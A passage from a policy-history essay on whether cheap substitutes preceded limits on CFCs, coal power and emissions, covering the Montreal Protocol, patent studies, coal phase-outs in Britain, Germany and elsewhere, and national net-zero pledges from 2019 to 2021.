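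CFCs were a small part of the price of the products that contained them, so even a much more expensive substitute would have raised that price only slightly. Suppose a refrigerator uses one kilogram of CFCs, which cost about $1.50 in 1987. A substitute at five times the price adds $6, and one at ten times adds $13.50, which is 1 to 3 percent of the price of a $500 refrigerator. Most buyers could afford the increase, but no manufacturer would choose the substitute without a rule that also applied to its competitors.

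### Pielke against Parson

Pielke's case for technology rests on the HFC-134a patent, more than 20 patent applications that DuPont made "immediately before and after" the treaty, and a 1988 remark by the head of DuPont's CFC division: "There is an opportunity for a billion-pound market out there." (The pounds are presumably a weight, since the world was already releasing nearly a billion pounds of these chemicals a year in the early 1970s.) Pielke concludes that DuPont backed regulation because it saw a business in the substitutes.

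The dates weaken this evidence. The total number of applications does not show who is right, because it combines those made before the treaty, which support his argument, with those made afterwards, which support his opponents. The remark about the market came after the treaty had begun to create that market. The 1980 patent predates the treaty, but it protected a method of making the chemical. It does not show that anyone had a factory to produce it or a compressor that would run on it for fifteen years.

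The legal scholar Edward Parson, who wrote the history *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, gave the opposite account in a reply that Grist published. He says that DuPont reported in 1979 that substitutes were possible in principle but would take ten years to develop and cost at least twice as much as CFCs. The company repeated that assessment at an EPA workshop in mid-1986, having done no research in between. American producers had accepted something like a freeze on emissions, but they protested loudly at a 50 percent cut while expanding their research. The many advances that proved substitutes would work began in early 1988, each for a particular chemical in a particular use.

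Parson also traces the story that DuPont had a secret breakthrough to a 1993 article based on interviews with executives of ICI, DuPont's British competitor. The description fits an article that Maxwell wrote with Sanford Weiner. If so, it is striking that Maxwell and Briscoe later described the breakthrough only as something European producers feared, and DuPont's progress on substitutes as limited.

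Parson is persuasive about the order of events, but his account is compatible with some of what Pielke says. At the 1986 workshop, officials and environmental campaigners presented DuPont's old assessment as good news, which Parson thinks helped the negotiations a little. The research of the 1970s had shown that the problem could be solved. It also gave companies a starting point, since few industries go from an idle programme to commercial production in about four years. The case may be a poor guide to steel or aviation, where nobody expects a limit to produce a cheap substitute so quickly.

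Pielke has also changed his position. His earlier article for Dialogue Earth had a section headed "Technology enabled political action", and asked why climate policy should not also put technology first. In the revised essay, he added "and vice versa" to the heading and removed the question about climate. Both versions quote the political scientist Karen Litfin, who compared the issue to the chicken and the egg because there could be no substitutes without regulation and, many people thought, no regulation without the promise of substitutes.

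### Dugoua's patent study

Benedick's evidence that the treaty changed what industry could do came from articles in a newspaper and a trade magazine. Dugoua set out to measure the treaty's effect. She listed 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs, 12 of them from an industry-backed report of December 1988. She then searched American patents and about 1.8 million scientific articles for every name of each molecule, including 39 other names for HCFC-22. The search found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. She dated each patent by its application, which is closer to the time of the research than the grant date.

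Patents on the 14 molecules were few and flat before 1987 and rose steeply afterwards. The rise could reflect a general boom in chemistry, so Dugoua compared these molecules with others that the treaty did not affect. She started with industrial chemicals that American law classes as hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, because they have many similar uses but no link to ozone. From these she chose the 28 whose patent counts had moved most like those of the substitutes before the treaty. The estimated effect is the rise in patents on the substitutes minus the rise for the comparison group.

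Before the treaty, the average substitute appeared in 5.4 new patents a year. From 1988 to 1992, it appeared in about 21 more patents a year than expected based on the comparison group, an increase of almost 400 percent. The increase for scientific articles was more than 500 percent. The effect on patents became statistically significant in 1989 and kept growing.

These figures count some documents more than once, because a patent that mentions three substitutes is counted three times. Dugoua therefore also treated the 14 molecules as a single group and counted each document once. For comparison she built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other chemicals chosen to match the group's record up to 1985. The increase was then 84 patents a year (about 135 percent) and 49 articles a year (about 177 percent). This is probably the better estimate of how much research the treaty prompted. To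 see whether chance could explain the result, she repeated the calculation for each comparison chemical as if the treaty had applied to it, and few showed a rise as large.

She also tested the claim that a company had secretly invented a substitute before the treaty. Such a company would have hurried to patent its invention before a competitor did once the treaty made it valuable, causing a jump in applications in late 1987. Instead, monthly applications rose gradually. Within weeks of the treaty, DuPont and its American competitor Allied did apply for some patents that later inventors cited heavily, so they probably had a modest lead. Of the 566 companies that patented substitutes after the treaty, 87 percent had never done so before, but the other 13 percent produced 57 percent of the patents.

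Dugoua identified six CFC substitutes with only industrial uses, such as large chillers and precision cleaning, and found that patents rose sharply for almost all of them. This suggests that public anger about the ozone hole did not drive the research on its own, because anger should have raised patents mainly for chemicals in goods that consumers buy.

The study strongly supports Parson by showing that companies worked on substitutes mainly after 1987. It is less clear about how much of the effect the treaty itself caused. The estimate includes everything that affected the substitutes in those years, including later amendments, national laws and new scientific findings. It also compares the actual world with one in which governments did little on their own, but if DuPont was right to expect strict American regulation, a national law would have prompted some of the same research. Patents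 also do not measure cost or quality. Most of the list dates from December 1988, so it may favour molecules that companies had already chosen to pursue by then.

The main estimates are the same in the working paper, Dugoua (2021), and the 2023 text of the same title. The 2023 text replaced the earlier paper's formal model of treaties, in which research lowers later costs, with a discussion. It also puts more emphasis on how cheap the first cuts in CFC use were, because companies could recycle the chemicals or use them more carefully. The published article, Dugoua (2025), dropped the percentages from its summary but makes the same argument, that Barrett's model of treaties is too pessimistic because it holds the cost of cutting emissions fixed.

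### How companies shaped the stricter limits

Governments tightened the treaty soon after signing it, but by then companies were often acting first. On 15 March 1988 an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere, by as much as 6 percent in winter. Less than a week later, DuPont decided to stop making CFCs. Parson calls the decision a panic, while Maxwell and Briscoe think the report only sped up a plan that dated from 1986.

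DuPont spent more than $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989, which together exceeded its spending in the late 1970s, without adjusting for inflation. In 1988 the trade press expected no commercial production of HFC-134a before 1993, but a year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990.

Hoechst, the largest German producer, announced in 1989 that it would stop making CFCs by 1995. That year the European Community and President George H. W. Bush both backed a phase-out by 2000, Bush on the condition that safe substitutes were available. In London in June 1990, the treaty's members agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. In Copenhagen in 1992, they extended the controls to HCFCs. The original 50 percent cut came before the substitutes, but the complete ban came after companies had committed to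 making them.

Falkner argues from this that calling the treaty technology-forcing misses the companies' influence. CFC users moved at very different speeds under the same treaty. Electronics firms had insisted that CFC-113 was essential, but in 1988 AT&T and a smaller company, Petroferm, announced that a naturally derived product could clean circuit boards. Other firms changed their manufacturing so that boards needed no cleaning. World use of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Refrigerator makers worked closely with the chemical companies and waited for them to supply a new coolant. The sector's use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to over 480,000 in 1990.

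The chemical companies did not always have the best substitute, either. In 1992 the environmental group Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build ten refrigerators that used hydrocarbons. By 1996 hydrocarbon systems had taken 90 percent of the German household market. They were little used in the United States, where safety rules kept them out and manufacturers had already chosen HFC-134a.

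The case gives less support to the view that public money must come first. Dugoua knows of no government programme that paid for research on CFC substitutes, and Falkner says the negotiating governments never seriously considered one. The fund created in London helped poorer countries adopt substitutes that others had already developed.

Sceptics who stress the power of asset owners can explain much of this. CFCs brought in 2.2 percent of DuPont's revenue in 1986 and about 0.5 percent of Hoechst's in the late 1980s, so a ban threatened neither company's survival. Both could also sell the replacements. Maxwell and Briscoe warned in 1997 that climate policy would not have these advantages, because its costs would fall heavily on particular industries. On this evidence, a limit can come before an affordable substitute if the substitute is already partly known, its extra cost is a small part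 of a larger product's price, and the producers expect to sell it.

### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

Even the successful substitutes caused harm. HFCs barely affect ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases, and a kilogram of HFC-134a warms the climate far more than a kilogram of carbon dioxide. Andersen and colleagues estimate that only about 15 percent of the uses that once relied on ozone-depleting chemicals moved to HFCs or similar compounds. In the rest, users switched to other technologies, contained the chemicals better or did without. But air conditioning was growing fast, and a 2009 study of its likely effect on the climate persuaded governments to act. The members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016 to phase down HFCs solely to protect the climate.

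Kigali looks more like a case in which substitutes came before the limit, since replacements were already on sale for some uses. But Honeywell and DuPont developed the best known of them, a coolant for car air conditioners, after a 2006 European law barred HFC-134a from new car models. American chemical companies with newer coolants to sell supported the Kigali Amendment, as DuPont had supported a limit on CFCs in 1986. Congress passed a law in December 2020 to cut American HFC production and imports by 85 percent by 2036, and the Senate approved the amendment in 2022 with votes from both parties. In 2025 the EPA proposed relaxing some of the deadlines for new equipment.

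## Coal: what made governments promise to close power plants

By June 2026, 65 national governments had promised to stop generating electricity from unabated coal, meaning coal burned without capturing the carbon dioxide. New solar and wind farms by then undercut new coal plants almost everywhere. But in the countries that acted early, coal power was often already declining before solar and wind became cheap, because of cheap gas, old plants, air-pollution law and carbon prices. Coal is therefore a less clear case of a cheap substitute making a limit possible than the 2026 prices suggest.

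### Britain, 1990 to 2024

Britain opened the world's first public coal power station in 1882. It closed its last, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, on 30 September 2024 (Electric Insights, *The UK leads the world in phasing out coal power*, 2024). The shares below come from Carbon Brief's *How the UK became the first G7 country to phase out coal*.

| Year | Coal's share of UK electricity | Events |
|---|---|---|
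| 1990 | 65% | Privatised companies start building gas plants |
| 2000 | 32% | Gas has replaced half of coal's output |
| 2012 | 39% | Coal has recovered while gas was expensive |
| 2015 | 22% | Old plants close, and the government proposes an end date of 2025 |
| 2016 | 9% | Gas plants run ahead of coal plants |
| 2020 | 1.8% | Two more plants close |
| 2023 | Just over 1% | One coal plant remains at the end of the year |
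| 2024 | Zero from October | Ratcliffe-on-Soar closes |

Coal power fell in the 1990s largely because gas had become cheaper and a new kind of turbine got more electricity out of it. Concern about the climate played little part. A 1988 European law also made coal plants more expensive to run by requiring cuts in sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. Within ten years, coal's output fell from more than 200 terawatt-hours to about 100, while gas rose from almost nothing to nearly 150. This fits the view that cheap substitutes come before limits, except that the substitute was another fossil fuel and nobody had to ban coal.

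After 2000 coal's output rose and fell with the price of gas. Three things then pushed it down for good.

A stricter European air-quality law took effect in 2008. Plant owners could either fit expensive pollution controls or run their plants for a limited number of hours and close them by 2015. Many British plants were old, so their owners chose to close them. E3G's *Consigned to history* puts the lost capacity at 8 gigawatts.

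Britain also built no replacements. In January 2008 a local council approved a new coal plant at Kingsnorth in Kent, which would have been the country's first in 24 years. Climate campaigners had already climbed the chimney of the old plant there in protest. In 2009 the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, ruled out new coal plants without carbon capture. Carbon capture proved too expensive, and the company cancelled the new plant in 2010.

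The carbon price probably mattered most. From April 2013, British power stations paid a tax called carbon price support on top of the EU's carbon price, which was then very low. The tax began at about £5 a tonne of carbon dioxide and reached £18 in April 2015. A coal plant emits about 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour and a modern gas plant about 0.4, so at £18 a tonne the tax added about £16 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from coal and £7 to one from gas. Britain already had gas plants that stood idle whenever coal was slightly cheaper, so companies could switch without building new ones. Wholesale gas prices also fell by about half between 2013 and 2016, which would have moved some generation from coal to gas even without the tax.

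The promise to end coal power came late in this sequence, after coal's share of electricity had already dropped from 39 to 22 percent. In November 2015 Amber Rudd, by then the energy secretary, proposed closing Britain's remaining coal plants by 2025, but said the government would go ahead only if it was confident that new gas plants could replace them. Offshore wind, which later became Britain's largest source of new electricity, still needed guaranteed prices far above the market price. In 2021, with coal's share below 2 percent, the government brought the deadline forward to October 2024.

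The deadline may still have had an effect, since an owner who knows that a plant must close in 2025 will not pay to refurbish it. But few owners had much to lose, because the plants would have been 53 years old on average by 2025, and British coal plants had usually closed at 44. Few miners remained to object either, since coal mining employment had fallen from more than 700,000 in the 1950s to fewer than 50,000 by 1990. E3G's *Insights from the UK coal phase out experience* concludes that an unplanned combination of market forces and regulation forced out coal.

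### What replaced British coal

Between 2012 and 2023, coal's yearly output fell by about 140 terawatt-hours and nuclear output by about 30 as old reactors closed, according to rounded official figures. Growth in renewable output made up for about 95 terawatt-hours of that loss, with some 60 from wind and the rest from solar and biomass. Lower demand made up for another 60, and higher net imports for about 12. Gas plants generated about as much in 2023 as in 2012.

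That last figure doesn't show the part gas played in between. From 2015 to 2016, gas's share of electricity rose from about 30 to 42 percent, while renewables barely grew. Wind then took over from gas. Without gas plants to replace coal power, the carbon tax would have raised electricity bills more and closed fewer coal plants.

The fall in demand was also partly accidental. Carbon Brief attributes it to efficiency rules, LED lighting and the move of some energy-intensive industry abroad, which shifts emissions without cutting them. The Drax power station converted four of its six coal units to biomass, burning wood pellets mostly from North America, and the effects on the climate are uncertain.

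Cheap renewable power explains the end of Britain's move away from coal better than the beginning. Renewables grew from 7 percent of electricity supply in 2010 to 44 percent in 2023 largely because the government guaranteed their income, and wind became cheap during that growth. Britain limited pollution, introduced public support for renewables and a carbon price, and then promised to end coal power.

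### Germany

Germany still had the young plants, working mines and influential unions that Britain had lost. In 2016 coal supplied 46 percent of its electricity, and about half of that coal came from German mines. In 2019 a government commission that included industry, unions and environmental groups proposed ending coal power by 2038, or by 2035 if possible. The Coal Phase-Out Act of 2020 made 2038 the legal deadline.

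The plan included €40 billion for the coal regions, plus compensation for companies and workers. In Britain the government paid nobody to close, according to REGlobal's *UK's transition from coal to clean energy*, because the plants were losing money before the deadline. (Some had earned payments for staying available in winter.)

Jewell, Vinichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Prospects for powering past coal*, compared the German plan with the usual lifetime of a German coal plant, 41 years. The plants due to close in 2022 would be 46 years old on average, and those due to close in 2030 would be 41, so most of them would have closed around then anyway. The difficult part of the plan was closing the remaining third in 2038, when they would be only 30 years old, about a decade early.

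They estimated that the exit would avoid between 0.6 and 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050. If the whole €40 billion is counted as the cost of avoiding those emissions, that is €25 to €67 a tonne. The true figure is uncertain because nobody knew how much of the aid was new money. In a wider comparison, *The cost of phasing out coal*, Nacke (2023) found that governments that speed up coal closures by political decision tend to pay compensation, at a cost per tonne roughly comparable to the EU carbon price.

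Since then, some closing dates have moved earlier and others later. In 2022 the German government agreed with the power company RWE to end lignite power in the Rhineland in 2030, eight years early. The agreement also let two old units due to close that December run until 2024, because Russia had cut gas supplies. The eastern coalfields kept the 2038 date. *Powering Past Coal Alliance* (Hoppe and Scheewel, 2026) reports that the coalition that took office in 2021 had hoped to move the whole exit to 2030 but never did, although experts expect most plants to close before 2038 for commercial reasons.

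Germany already had cheap solar power and a large renewable-energy industry when the commission met. It still set an end date for coal almost twenty years away, and paid to get it. This supports the theory that owners resist in proportion to what they stand to lose. Cheap clean power probably lowered the cost of replacing the coal, but it did not help miners or the owners of ten-year-old plants.

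### Who joined the Powering Past Coal Alliance

Canada and the United Kingdom founded the Powering Past Coal Alliance in 2017. Its government members promise to build no new unabated coal plants and to close existing ones by 2030 in the EU and the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Developing countries originally had until 2050, but their deadline is now 2040.

In 2019 the alliance had 30 national members, half of which had no coal plants. Jewell and colleagues used a database of the world's power stations to work out how old each member's plants would be on the promised closing date.

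| Country | Average age in 2019 | Promised date | Average age at that date | Usual lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 47 | 2025 | 53 | 44 |
| Canada | 33 | 2030 | 44 | 41 |
| Denmark | 33 | 2030 | 44 | 40 |
| Italy | 32 | 2025 | 38 | 48 |
| Netherlands | 10 | 2030 | 21 | 36 |

Most members had promised to close plants that were near the end of their lives. The exception was the Netherlands, which promised to close three plants that had opened only in 2015.

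The researchers estimated that the promised early closures would avoid 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2019 and 2050, assuming each plant would otherwise have run for its country's usual lifetime. More than 70 percent of that saving would come from Italy, the Netherlands, Israel and Canada. The world's existing coal plants would emit about 150 times as much over their remaining lives. The estimated saving falls to 0.5 billion tonnes if plants normally last 30 years and rises to 2.5 billion if they last 50. If gas replaces the coal, the saving drops by half.

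They then looked for what distinguished members from other countries among the 69 that got at least 1 percent of their electricity from coal, 14 of which were members. They used a logistic regression to estimate how each of eleven characteristics changed the odds of joining. Richer countries, and those with open and independent governments, were more likely to join, while countries with a large coal sector were less likely. The simplest model that fitted well used only coal's share of electricity and the quality of government. The age of the plants and the share of wind and solar power had much weaker effects once the model included the other characteristics.

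None of the eleven characteristics was the local cost of clean power, so the study can't show that cost was irrelevant. With only fourteen members, it is also hard to separate characteristics that tend to go together, such as wealth and good government. The study does show that a weak coal sector was not enough on its own. Jewell and colleagues note that a government with a declining coal industry can also choose to prop it up, as some post-Soviet countries have done.

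The study also estimated that, among the 18 largest coal users, Spain, Germany, Japan, the United States and Australia each had more than a 5 percent chance of joining. Germany joined that year, and Spain and the United States joined later. Japan and Australia had still not joined in June 2026. South Korea, which was not one of the five, joined in November 2025 with the world's seventh-largest coal fleet. According to the Powering Past Coal Alliance (2025), South Korea will close 40 of its 61 plants by 2040. It has not set closing dates for the other 21, which are presumably the younger ones.

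Joining has prompted some governments to do more. Morocco joined in 2023, when coal supplied more than 60 percent of its electricity, and two years later it set a 2040 closing date, conditional on enough foreign support. Experts whom Hoppe and Scheewel cite attribute the date to its membership. Membership did not speed up Germany's exit, and New Zealand and Norway do not mention a coal exit in their latest climate plans.

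### Modelling the alliance's spread

By April 2022 the alliance had 48 national members, which generated 6.1 percent of the world's coal-fired electricity. Bi, Bauer and Jewell (2023), in *Coal-exit alliance must confront freeriding sectors to propel Paris-aligned momentum*, asked whether it could spread to the rest of the world by itself. They used two predictors of joining, high income per person and a low share of coal in electricity.

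Their method starts with REMIND, a model of the world's energy economy, which calculates how much coal each country will use under current policies. A formula fitted to the earlier data turns coal's share and income into a probability of joining the alliance. Every country above a threshold, 50 percent in the main version, must close its coal plants by the alliance's deadline. REMIND then runs again without those plants, and their closure changes fuel prices and coal use everywhere. This loop runs for OECD countries in 2025 and for the others in 2045. The researchers repeated it for three thresholds, three scenarios for recovery from the COVID-19 pandemic and two versions of the promise, one covering coal power and the other all uses of coal.

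In the main version, the 182 countries that join had 82 percent of coal-fired generation in 2020. Yet the closures deliver only about 1 percent of the extra cut in coal use that a 1.5°C path needs by 2100. When power stations stop buying coal, its price falls, by 8 percent in 2050, and other users buy more. For every unit of coal the power stations give up, others burn an extra 0.54 units. Between 85 and 90 percent of this leakage happens inside the member countries, in factories and in plants that turn coal into liquid fuel. Barrett's "trade leakage", by contrast, crosses borders. If the promise covers all coal, it closes about half of the gap in coal use and a quarter of the gap in emissions.

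The size of this leakage depends on the doubtful assumption that coal-based liquid fuels will become a major source of energy for transport. Because of this assumption, electricity accounts for only 16 percent of coal use from 2020 to 2100 in REMIND's baseline, compared with about 60 percent in 2015. Very few countries make such fuels on a large scale today, and cheap electric cars make a boom in them less likely. Bi and colleagues reply that other models also project growing coal use in industry and transport, so the risk is real. They are right about the direction of the effect, but the 1 percent estimate is probably too pessimistic.

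How far the alliance spreads also depends on how many new coal plants countries build first. If they built heavily after the pandemic, world coal capacity would reach 2,320 gigawatts in 2025, and China would stay below the 50 percent threshold even in 2045. At their usual pace of building, capacity would be 1,850 gigawatts and China would join. Actual capacity was about 2,175 gigawatts at the end of 2024, closer to the heavy-building case. In the model, the chance that the whole world joins is about 2 percent.

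### China and India

China makes and installs more solar panels than any other country, yet in 2024 it also began building nearly 95 gigawatts of coal plants, the most in about a decade. India has also added solar power quickly while planning more coal. Eco-Business' *COP31 hosts Türkiye and Australia pursue coal expansion ahead of climate talks* (2026) describes an October 2026 report by the campaign group Urgewald, which ranks the coal expansion plans of China, India and Indonesia above those of Türkiye and Australia. Neither China nor India belongs to the alliance or has a date for ending coal power.

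The differences in plant age and demand growth that Jewell and colleagues found explain much of this. In 2019, the median coal plant was 12 years old in China and 14 in India, compared with 33 in the alliance's member countries. Electricity demand grew by 116 percent in China and 90 percent in India in the decade to 2016, but by an average of 1.5 percent in the member countries. A country whose demand doubles in ten years can install a lot of solar power without closing any coal plants.

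Contracts also protect existing plants from cheaper competitors. *How to Retire Early*, a study of nearly 2,500 coal plants by the American clean-energy nonprofit RMI and two partners, estimated in about 2020 that new renewables with batteries would already cost less than running 39 percent of the world's coal capacity. It expected that share to reach 73 percent by 2025. But long-term contracts and fixed tariffs shielded 93 percent of capacity from competition. For example, a utility might have to pay a coal plant $35 per megawatt-hour whether or not it runs, plus $25 for fuel when it does. Switching to solar power with batteries at $50 would save the utility only the $25, even though coal costs $60 in total. The world had more coal capacity in 2025 than in 2020, despite RMI's cost forecast.

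People who think governments adopt limits only once substitutes are cheap can reasonably reply that solar power can't replace a coal plant without storage, and that solar with storage became competitive with existing coal in China only very recently. China also pays coal plants to stay available, so a new plant doesn't necessarily mean more coal burned. Coal-fired generation fell slightly in both countries in 2025 while capacity grew. Cheap solar power may therefore be reducing coal use without any limit on coal, as it did with gas for some hours of the day in Texas.

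China's plants may also close sooner than their age suggests, because Chinese coal plants have historically run for only about 22 years. If China sets a closing date in the 2030s, the age of its plants will be as good an explanation as the price of solar power. Nacke estimates that European-style compensation for China and India to close plants faster, at the speed climate targets require, might take most or all of the $100 billion a year that rich countries have pledged in climate finance.

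### The United States

American coal power declined largely because drilling in shale rock made gas cheap. Coal supplied about half of the country's electricity in 2005 and about 15 percent in 2024. No national limit on carbon dioxide from existing plants took effect in those years, although a 2012 limit on mercury led some old plants to close. The United States joined the Powering Past Coal Alliance only in December 2023. Its climate envoy, John Kerry, said that the first step was to stop building new unabated coal plants, S&P Global reported. American companies had almost entirely stopped building them by then.

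The Trump administration reversed this policy in 2025, along with many other climate measures. That May the Department of Energy used emergency powers to order the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open past its planned closing date, and then renewed the order. By the end of September this had cost the plant's owner about $80 million. The department argued that the region might run short of electricity, and demand was growing. But the owner had already bought a gas plant to replace Campbell, so the government was keeping a coal plant open against its owner's judgement. The department later issued similar orders for plants in other states.

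The case supports the sceptics' prediction that a government may protect a polluting product even when it costs more than the alternative. It is weaker evidence about renewables, because the alternative was mostly gas.

Hoppe and Scheewel still counted the United States as a member in June 2026, when the alliance's 65 national members produced 11 percent of the world's coal power. American plants probably account for about 7 of those 11 percentage points. Without the United States, the alliance's share is roughly 4 percent, about the same as in 2019.

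## Net-zero pledges, 2019 to 2021, and the fall in clean-energy costs

Between June 2019 and November 2021, most of the world's large economies promised to reach net zero, meaning they would cut their emissions until removals, for example by new forests, balanced whatever was left. The pledges covered farming, steel and aviation as well as power stations, and none of the largest fell due before 2050. The pledges have several possible explanations. An obvious one is that solar panels, wind turbines and batteries had become much cheaper over the previous decade.

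### The wave

The idea of net zero came from climate science. In 2009 researchers showed that eventual warming depends largely on the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, so the world keeps warming until net emissions stop. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments aimed to balance emissions and removals in the second half of the century. Sweden was the first country to put a mid-century net-zero date into law, in 2017, and Britain was the first large economy to do so.

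The target years below for China, the EU and India come from the climate initiative Speed & Scale (2025). The information on which pledges are law in Japan and South Korea comes from GlobeChart's *Net-Zero Pledges*, an unofficial data page.

| Government | Date of pledge | Target year | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | June 2019 | 2050 | In law from the start |
| European Union | December 2019 | 2050 | Now in law |
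| China | September 2020 | 2060 | Target kept |
| Japan | October 2020 | 2050 | Now in law |
| South Korea | October 2020 | 2050 | Now in law |
| United States | 2021 | 2050 | Abandoned in 2025 |
| India | November 2021 | 2070 | Target kept |

According to *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (Straub, Smit and colleagues, 2025), the yearly survey by the research group Net Zero Tracker, net-zero pledges covered 16 percent of the world economy around the time Britain legislated. The share then rose to 68 percent, and to 91 percent once the United States and India had joined.

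The number of countries is a less useful measure. The group counted 124 in December 2020 and only 137 in September 2025. Many of the early countries had only signed the Climate Ambition Alliance, a 2019 declaration, and the group recorded their targets as "proposed" or "in discussion".

### Britain's cost estimate

The best evidence that costs mattered comes from Britain. The Climate Change Act of 2008 committed the country to cut its emissions to 80 percent below their 1990 level by 2050. In May 2019 the government's official climate advisers recommended net zero for the same year. The announcement, the Committee on Climate Change's *Phase out greenhouse gas emissions by 2050 to end UK contribution* (2019), explained that some key technologies had become cheap enough to bring net zero within the cost already accepted for the weaker target. (The committee is now called the Climate Change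 Committee.)

Millar's committee slides, *Reaching net-zero emissions in the UK*, show the official estimates side by side under the words "More effort, same cost".

| Year of estimate | Target for 2050 | Estimated yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 60% cut in carbon dioxide | 0.5–2% of GDP |
| 2008 | 80% cut in all greenhouse gases | 1–2% of GDP |
| 2019 | 100% cut in all greenhouse gases | 1–2% of GDP |

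A stricter emissions target can cost the same as a weaker one did before if the savings on easy cuts pay for the hard ones. For example, if each percentage point of emission cuts cost 0.02 percent of GDP in 2008, an 80 percent cut would have cost 1.6 percent. If cheaper technology then halved the cost of those 80 points to 0.8 percent, the last 20 points could cost 0.04 percent each, twice the 2008 rate, and a 100 percent cut would still cost 1.6 percent.

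In its own plan, the committee found that fairly easy and cheap measures would cut emissions by 77 percent. Pushing every available measure as far as seemed realistic would bring the cut to 96 percent. The last 4 percent would have to come from options it called speculative, such as synthetic fuels.

The comparison is weaker than the slogan suggests, because net zero could have cost nearly twice as much as the 80 percent target and still fallen within the range of 1 to 2 percent of GDP. It is also a little suspicious that the upper estimate stayed at 2 percent while the target rose from 60 to 80 to 100 percent. Advisers may work out roughly what politicians will pay and then recommend the strictest target that fits. If so, the figures are even stronger evidence that cost determines ambition, but weaker evidence of what net zero will cost.

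But some of the committee's assumptions were cautious. It capped wind and solar at 60 percent of electricity and said a higher share, if it proved safe, would make the system far cheaper. It also expected electric cars to save money by 2030.

Politicians cited the cost finding in Parliament. On 12 June 2019, a minister told the House of Lords that the cost was "within the same range as the original 80% target" and that the government's own assessment broadly matched this (Parallel Parliament, *UK Net Zero Emissions Target Debate*, 2019). Montford, a critic of the figure, recalls in *It's time for an honest debate about the true cost* that MPs noted it approvingly when they debated the law.

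Parliament approved a total national cost before the government had worked out who would pay it. The Committee on Climate Change had warned that policies would fail if people thought the costs were unfair, and had asked the Treasury to study how to share them. According to HM Treasury's *Net Zero Review*, the terms of reference for that study date from November 2019, five months after the law passed.

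Millar's slides are on the Czech environment ministry's website, so British advisers evidently thought their cost comparison would interest other countries. Other governments also made economic arguments. When Japan's prime minister, Yoshihide Suga, announced his country's target in October 2020, he told parliament that climate action was no longer a constraint on growth. His argument was closer to Schmidt and Sewerin's point about new industries than to a claim that net zero had become cheaper. No other government seems to have published a comparison as direct as Britain's.

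### What changed between 2016 and 2019

In 2016 the same committee had twice told the government that Britain would eventually need a stricter target but that it was too early to set one. According to Carbon Brief's *The UK should reach 'net-zero' climate goal by 2050, says CCC* (2019), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific body, published a report on the risks of warming above 1.5°C on 8 October 2018. A week later the British, Scottish and Welsh governments asked the committee when the country should reach net zero.

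The IPCC report almost certainly prompted the request, since clean-energy costs had been falling for years and did not change unusually that week. But costs had fallen further since 2016. In 2017 British offshore wind developers signed contracts at prices far below earlier forecasts, and offshore wind and batteries are the slides' main examples of technology that had become cheaper than expected.

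The official papers probably understate how much cost mattered. The Climate Change Act let ministers change the 2050 target only if there had been significant developments in climate science or in European or international law or policy, so cheaper wind farms were not legal grounds for a change. Even a government that cared mainly about cost would have had to justify the change with the IPCC report and the Paris Agreement, as the committee did.

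The committee's advice for Scotland and Wales shows that feasibility mattered too. All three governments had read the same IPCC report, yet the committee recommended net zero by 2045 for Scotland and only a 95 percent cut by 2050 for Wales. Scotland has more room for trees and restored peat, while Wales has less capacity to store carbon dioxide and a lot of farming. Chris Stark, the committee's chief executive, said the committee had worried about setting a target that would not last.

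Most likely, the IPCC report prompted the government to ask its advisory committee about a net-zero target, and cheaper technology allowed the committee to recommend one. If costs had not fallen, the committee might well have repeated its advice to wait.

### Rival explanations in other countries

The IPCC report helps to explain why most governments chose 2050, since it found that carbon dioxide emissions should reach net zero around the middle of the century. If each government had worked out when it could afford net zero, the dates would probably be more scattered. The report cannot explain the earliest pledges, because Sweden passed its net-zero law in 2017 and California's governor committed the state to net zero in September 2018, both before the report came out.

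Protest movements are a weaker explanation. Extinction Rebellion, the British campaign that blocked roads in London in April 2019, began protesting after the government had asked for advice. It may have helped speed the law through, because a poll published around 1 May found public concern about climate change at its highest in at least a decade. But no protest movement of that kind pushed China into its pledge, which mattered most for emissions.

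Imitation and diplomacy fit the timing of the East Asian pledges best. China announced its target on 22 September 2020, Japan on 26 October and South Korea on 28 October. No change in solar panel prices over those five weeks could account for three pledges. The British committee had argued that a strong target would encourage other countries and that a weak one could undermine the EU's plans. Britain then hosted the Glasgow climate conference, where India made its pledge.

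Brazil's case suggests that some of these pledges committed governments to little. In 2021 President Jair Bolsonaro announced a 2050 target that depended on money from abroad and had no binding policy to meet it. Straub and colleagues add that his government significantly weakened Brazil's nearer-term climate pledge. Cheap clean energy cannot explain why a government would strengthen its 2050 promise while weakening the one it would have to act on sooner.

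Net-zero pledges were also easy to make because their deadlines were decades away. At the 3.5 percent annual discount rate used in Carbon Brief's figures for electric cars, a cost of £40 billion in 2050 counts as about £14 billion to a government deciding in 2020, and the same cost in 2070 counts as about £7 billion. The ministers who make the pledges will also have left office long before then. But distant promises were just as easy in 1988, when Barrett's four European countries promised cuts they did not make. The distant deadlines therefore explain why so many governments could make pledges, but not why the wave of pledges began in 2019.

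Low interest rates are a weak explanation for the same reason. They made solar and wind farms cheaper to finance, but rates had been low since the financial crisis a decade earlier. When rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, nearly all governments kept their net-zero targets.

The United States is the clearest case for separating the effect of costs from that of party politics. Joe Biden's administration adopted a 2050 net-zero target in 2021, soon after he took office, and Donald Trump's abandoned it in 2025. Solar power and batteries were cheaper in 2025 than in 2021, so lower costs cannot explain the reversal.

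Outside Britain, the evidence that falling costs helped bring about net-zero pledges is mostly circumstantial. Cheaper technology probably made the promises sound believable everywhere, but each country's timing depended more on science, diplomacy and elections. This should become easier to test because in July 2026 Net Zero Tracker released a record of pledges made since 2015, which researchers can compare with local costs.

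### Company pledges

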